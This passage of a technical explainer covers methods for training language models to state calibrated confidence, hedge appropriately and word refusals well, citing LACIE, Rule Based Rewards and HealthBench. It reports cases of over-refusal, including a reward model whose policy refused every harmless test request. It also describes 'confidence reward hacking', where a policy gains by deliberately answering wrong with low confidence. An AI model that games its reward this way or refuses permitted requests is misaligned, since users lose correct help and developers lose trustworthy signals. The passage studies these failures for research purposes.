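A long response can contain twenty claims, and one confidence score can't describe them all. *Think Through Uncertainty*, from April 2026, has the policy list its claims and give each one a confidence score. In a biography, for instance, an unverified date might get 0.3.

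An automatic checker then searches for evidence on every claim. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, revises the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them, with instructions to leave the claims unchanged. A score should be above 0.8 if the evidence supports the claim, close to 0 if it doesn't, and about 0.5 if the search was inconclusive. The revised response is labeled as the preferred one. The result is very close to a style-swapped pair, except that a style-swapped pair is labeled a tie and this label depends on evidence.

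On FactBench, a test of long factual responses, training Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.605 to 0.648 and the share of correct claims from 78% to 83%. Calibration error stayed at 0.16 and the Brier score became slightly worse, so the model became better at ranking its claims by reliability, but its confidence levels didn't match its accuracy any better.

A final round of training rewarded correct claims but excluded the confidence scores from the update, to keep the policy from becoming confident about everything. AUROC rose again, to 0.667. The method's main drawback is that every claim needs a search and a verdict before anyone can build a pair.

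### Training for what a listener concludes

Both these methods use numbers, but readers also judge confidence from details, tone and anecdotes. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) cover all of these cues in *LACIE* by asking whether a listener would believe the answer.

They had Mistral 7B, the speaker, write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another copy of the model played the listener and decided whether to accept each response. Telling the listener to ignore what it knew about the question didn't work well, so the researchers removed the answer itself from the text and left only the phrasing around it. They then ranked the outcomes:

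1. Right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. Right but rejected
3. Wrong but accepted

This produced about 14,000 preference pairs, which were used to train three speaker models directly, without a reward model. The two responses in each pair were written separately rather than one being rewritten from the other, so rewriting can't change the meaning, but the responses may differ in many ways besides confidence.

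For the three base models, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance rose by 21 points on average. In a more important test, five crowdworkers accepted or rejected answers to 100 questions, and the researchers dropped the questions to which a worker already knew the answer. Workers accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral 7B and 17 from the trained one, a drop of 47%. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 with the original model to 30 with the trained one. This is good evidence that the training transfers from a simulated listener to real ones, though with five workers and fewer than 80 questions per model, the size of the effect is uncertain.

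The trained model also declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1% before training, usually where the original model would have been wrong. On TruthfulQA, its truthfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Its tone also suffered. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it added "Duh" to a correct answer with a stated confidence of 100%.

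The ranking also treats a wrong answer that the listener rejects as equal to a correct answer that the listener accepts, so the speaker could do well by giving wrong answers in a doubtful voice. This doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on the questions the models answered stayed about the same. Still, a developer who adapts the method should rank correct, accepted answers above all others.

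### Scoring confidence directly

Pairs record which version won but not by how much, and earlier sections showed that this alone can teach a policy to drop hedges it needs. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule avoids the problem by using the size of the loss. *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives a policy 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss for its stated confidence q. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

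p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². That reward increases with p, so the policy also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other combinations of correctness and confidence lack this second property. The table shows the expected reward for stating the true probability. In every row, a policy could instead give an answer that is almost certainly wrong, state a confidence near zero, and get a reward of about 0.

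| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Brier loss only | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.09 |

With the logarithmic loss, which is also a proper scoring rule, a policy does better by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the weight of the Brier loss has the same effect below 50%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on realistic datasets, and works out which rewards prevent it.

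*Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs were removed, so many questions were hard to answer with certainty. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier loss reduced the calibration error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62%. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.46 without the Brier loss and 0.21 with it, so much of the improvement carried over, but not all.

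Developers can also choose whether to discourage overstated or understated confidence more. One reward that Tan and colleagues study gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Expected reward is still highest when c is the true probability of being right. But if that probability is 0.8, stating 0.9 loses about twice as much expected reward as stating 0.7. This suits medical questions better than simply raising the penalty for wrong answers, which would reward understating the probability.

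When the policy states its confidence also matters. Before starting, a reasoning model can only estimate how often it solves problems of that kind, but afterwards it can judge the answer it produced. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from both points. It trains the early rating to match the share of correct attempts at the prompt, and the late one to match whether this particular answer is right. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a mathematics dataset, calibration error was about half that of the best method with a single rating. The distinction also applies to hedges, since "I may not be able to solve this" and "I think the answer is 12" make different claims.

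### Why long responses weaken the signal

Scoring rules work well when a response has one answer and one confidence level. *Think Through Uncertainty* also tried them on long responses, with a reward that summed correctness and calibration over all claims. But responses to the same prompt contain different claims, and differences in how many are right outweigh differences in calibration.

Suppose each claim earns 1 point if it is right, plus 1 minus its Brier loss. Response A makes ten claims, gets nine right, and states 0.9 confidence in each. Response B makes ten claims and gets seven right, stating 0.9 confidence in those seven and 0.2 in the three wrong ones.

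| | Correctness | Calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 9.10 | 18.10 |
| Response B | 7 | 9.81 | 16.81 |

B's confidence is much more useful to a reader, but A gets the higher reward. Training then reinforces everything in A, including the 0.9 on its wrong claim. A preference pair avoids this by comparing A with a copy that differs only in that figure.

In the experiment, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Sampling 16 responses to each prompt instead of 4 raised AUROC only from 0.608 to 0.620, still below the 0.648 from preference pairs. Using this kind of reinforcement learning for calibration alone did no better on AUROC (0.602), although it gave a lower calibration error than the pairs. Pairs are therefore the better choice if telling good claims from bad ones matters more than the exact confidence numbers. That seems the right priority for someone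 deciding which parts of a long answer to check.

### Grading the parts of a refusal separately

A refusal has no single answer to check, but a developer can split it into parts and grade each one. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They wrote short statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a brief apology, that it says it can't comply, or that it criticises the user's request or values. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the policy's reward is

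total = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The researchers fit the weights w to synthetic responses ranked according to the rules. For example, a clean refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a response with forbidden content. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the graders' instructions.

Separate weights are useful because the parts of a refusal often change together. In the earlier example, a rewriter deleted an apology along with a useful alternative, so a tie label spread the correction over both. With separate grades, a developer can set the value of the apology to zero without changing the value of the alternative.

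In human evaluations, a model trained this way avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of the requests it should have answered. A model trained on human safety comparisons scored 100% and 85%, so it was safer but refused many more harmless requests. But the human comparisons did better on refusal style. In automatic tests of a smaller model, 94% of refusals had the ideal form after training on human comparisons, compared with 77% after training with rule-based rewards.

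The rules also take work to apply. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, so a small grader can ruin the method. Someone also has to decide what a good refusal is. For requests such as criminal advice, this experiment treated a brief apology and a statement of inability, with little else, as ideal. That rewards "I can't" even when it isn't true, and discourages longer refusals that offer users alternatives. A developer could add statements such as "the reason given is true" and "the alternative fits what the user needs", though these are harder to grade than whether a response contains an apology.

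Mu and colleagues also report that their first model trained on human comparisons refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data included a refusal as a losing response, so refusals won about three times as often as they lost. The safety data were only 1% of the reward model's training set. A similar imbalance in hedging pairs could plausibly do as much damage.

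### Uncertainty that a question could remove

Graded criteria can also work for hedges if they are specific. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses graded criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion describes something a response should or shouldn't do, and a response that meets it gets the positive or negative points assigned to it. But *ExecRubrics* (2026) objects that with a criterion like "does not overstate certainty", another judge must still decide what counts as overstating.

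One way to be more specific is to separate the reasons for uncertainty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that part of the dataset has tags, agreed on by physicians, for three situations. Some prompts involve uncertainty that could be reduced, because the user left something out or phrased the question ambiguously. Others involve only uncertainty that can't be reduced, because the medicine is unsettled. The rest involve no uncertainty.

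Different kinds of uncertainty call for different wording. If a parent asks about a rash without saying when it appeared, a good response asks when it appeared instead of saying "it might be an allergy." If experts don't know whether a treatment works for a condition, asking the user won't help, and the honest answer is a hedge. When there is no uncertainty, a plain statement is best. A rewriter told to "make this less uncertain" could wrongly delete the question in the first case and the hedge in the second.

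*Green Shielding* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its grader flags only responses that say the diagnosis is uncertain because information is missing or unclear, so a list of possible diagnoses isn't enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that even physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Disagreement was highest for criteria about seeking context (30%) and lowest for those about hedging (19%). Labels for hedging may therefore be more reliable than labels for when to ask a question. However, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so this pattern is a weak guide to any particular case.

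### Six candidate pairs

Suppose a rewriter produces the following six pairs, and a developer has to label each one or leave it out.

| Change | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "AI can make mistakes", which ends every response | Tie | A sentence that accompanies every answer says nothing about this one. |
| "Insulin is probably made in the pancreas" → "Insulin is made in the pancreas" | Prefer the plain version | The claim is true and well established, so the hedge misleads. |
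| "Insulin is probably made in the liver" → "Insulin is made in the liver" | Prefer the hedged version | The claim is false, and the hedge gives the reader a reason to check it. |
| "I'm sorry, but I won't help you read his messages" → "I won't help you read his messages" | Tie | The decision and the amount of help stay the same. |
| Delete "A lawyer can ask the court to order their disclosure" from a refusal to someone getting divorced | Prefer the version with the sentence | The user can act on it. |
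| "I can't help with that" → "I won't help with that" | Exclude | The right label depends on whether the model is able to help, and "can't" may also mean "not allowed to". |

Swapping the labels of the two insulin pairs would make both wrong, even though the edit is the same in each. The data should include both kinds of pair in roughly equal numbers, along with the ordinary pairs this scheme needs, in which the answer naming the pancreas is preferred to the one naming the liver.

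Insulin is an easy case because a competent policy will almost never get it wrong. On harder questions, one right answer may be luck. A developer can adopt Finlay and colleagues' target for early ratings and ask the policy the same question ten times. If it is right six times, the hedged version should win even in a pair where the answer happens to be right. If readers take the hedge to mean 60%, the plain version should win only when the policy is right more than about eight times in ten. This keeps the label close to the one a proper scoring rule would give, but it requires ten samples per question, and a new policy would need new labels.

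Prompts in which a user talks about harming themselves should stay out of the tie set for apologies. Under Mu and colleagues' rules, responses to these prompts should include an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state, so deleting it would defeat part of the response's purpose.

The pair that contrasts "can't" with "won't" could be labeled as a preference if the developer knows whether the model is able to do what was asked. If the model has no access to live prices, "I can't look that up" is better than "I won't". If the request is for malware that the model could write, "I won't" is more accurate. If the developer doesn't know what the model can do, even labeling the pair a tie could be wrong.

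### Checking that a rewrite kept its meaning

It is safest to make these edits with a short script instead of a language model. A script can delete "probably" or a fixed disclaimer and leave the rest of the text unchanged, while language models often also correct typos or add facts. Someone should still check the edited sentences, since deleting "probably" from "if it's probably bacterial, start antibiotics" changes the instruction.

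Model-written rewrites must be checked, and one general question isn't enough. In CROME, a model was asked whether a rewrite had changed only conciseness, and it approved one that contradicted itself. Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than on complicated instructions. They ran graders that answer such questions on each synthetic response, and regenerated any response that lacked the intended traits. For a swapped pair, a developer should run the same graders on both versions and keep the pair only if the intended answer changes and all the others stay the same.

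The claims in the two versions need a separate comparison. A model can strip the hedges and list the claims in each version, and any claim that appears in only one list disqualifies the pair. This would catch a rewriter that changed "probably 400 milligrams" to "a moderate dose".

The last check for ties should be to show each version to a different group of people and ask them how likely the claim is to be true and what they would do next. If the groups answer differently, the two versions aren't equivalent to readers, even if the graders judged them equivalent. This is too expensive to do for every pair but feasible for a few dozen pairs of each type.

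### What to measure afterwards

A reward model can pass every test on swapped pairs while the policy trained with it becomes worse calibrated, so the important measurements are on the policy. Finlay and colleagues point out that calibration error alone can mislead. A policy that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer has zero calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The problem also shows in its Brier score of 0.21, since a policy with the same accuracy could score close to zero by stating near 100% confidence in its right answers and near 0% in its wrong ones.

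The simplest useful measures of verbal confidence are how often the policy hedges right answers and how often it hedges wrong ones. A correction has worked if the gap between these rates widens. If both rates fall together, the policy has only learned to sound surer. Accuracy and the share of unanswered questions should be reported too, because LACIE's gains came with many more refusals to answer. A small test with readers, like the one Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran, can show whether people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

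For refusals, developers should count how many harmless requests the model refuses, how many refusals give the true reason, and how many offer an alternative the user could act on. They should also check how often a response that leaves something out includes a note saying so. Shorter or more polite refusals are an improvement only if these measures do not get worse.

### When nobody can check the answer

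Many responses can't be checked against an answer key. A developer can still use Leng and colleagues' approach for these, since it needs only preferences, but should keep their filter, which selects only pairs with a large difference in quality. Even then, a response may have been rejected because it was rude or badly organised, which is not a reason to train for lower confidence.

Asking the policy the same question repeatedly can't replace an answer key, because a policy can give the same wrong answer every time. A failed search can't replace one either, because a search can fail when a fact is obscure rather than doubtful. *Think Through Uncertainty* assigns about 0.5 to claims when a search is inconclusive. That is a sensible default for a biography, but a policy trained on it would express too little confidence in correct claims about obscure subjects. Leaving inconclusive claims out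 of the pairs avoids this.

Expert criteria can partly substitute for verified answers in fields like medicine, where physicians can often agree on whether a response should hedge even if they can't verify the diagnosis. Where they disagree, a developer should exclude the pair rather than label it a tie, because a tie would teach the reward model that the two wordings are equally good, which the disagreement doesn't establish.
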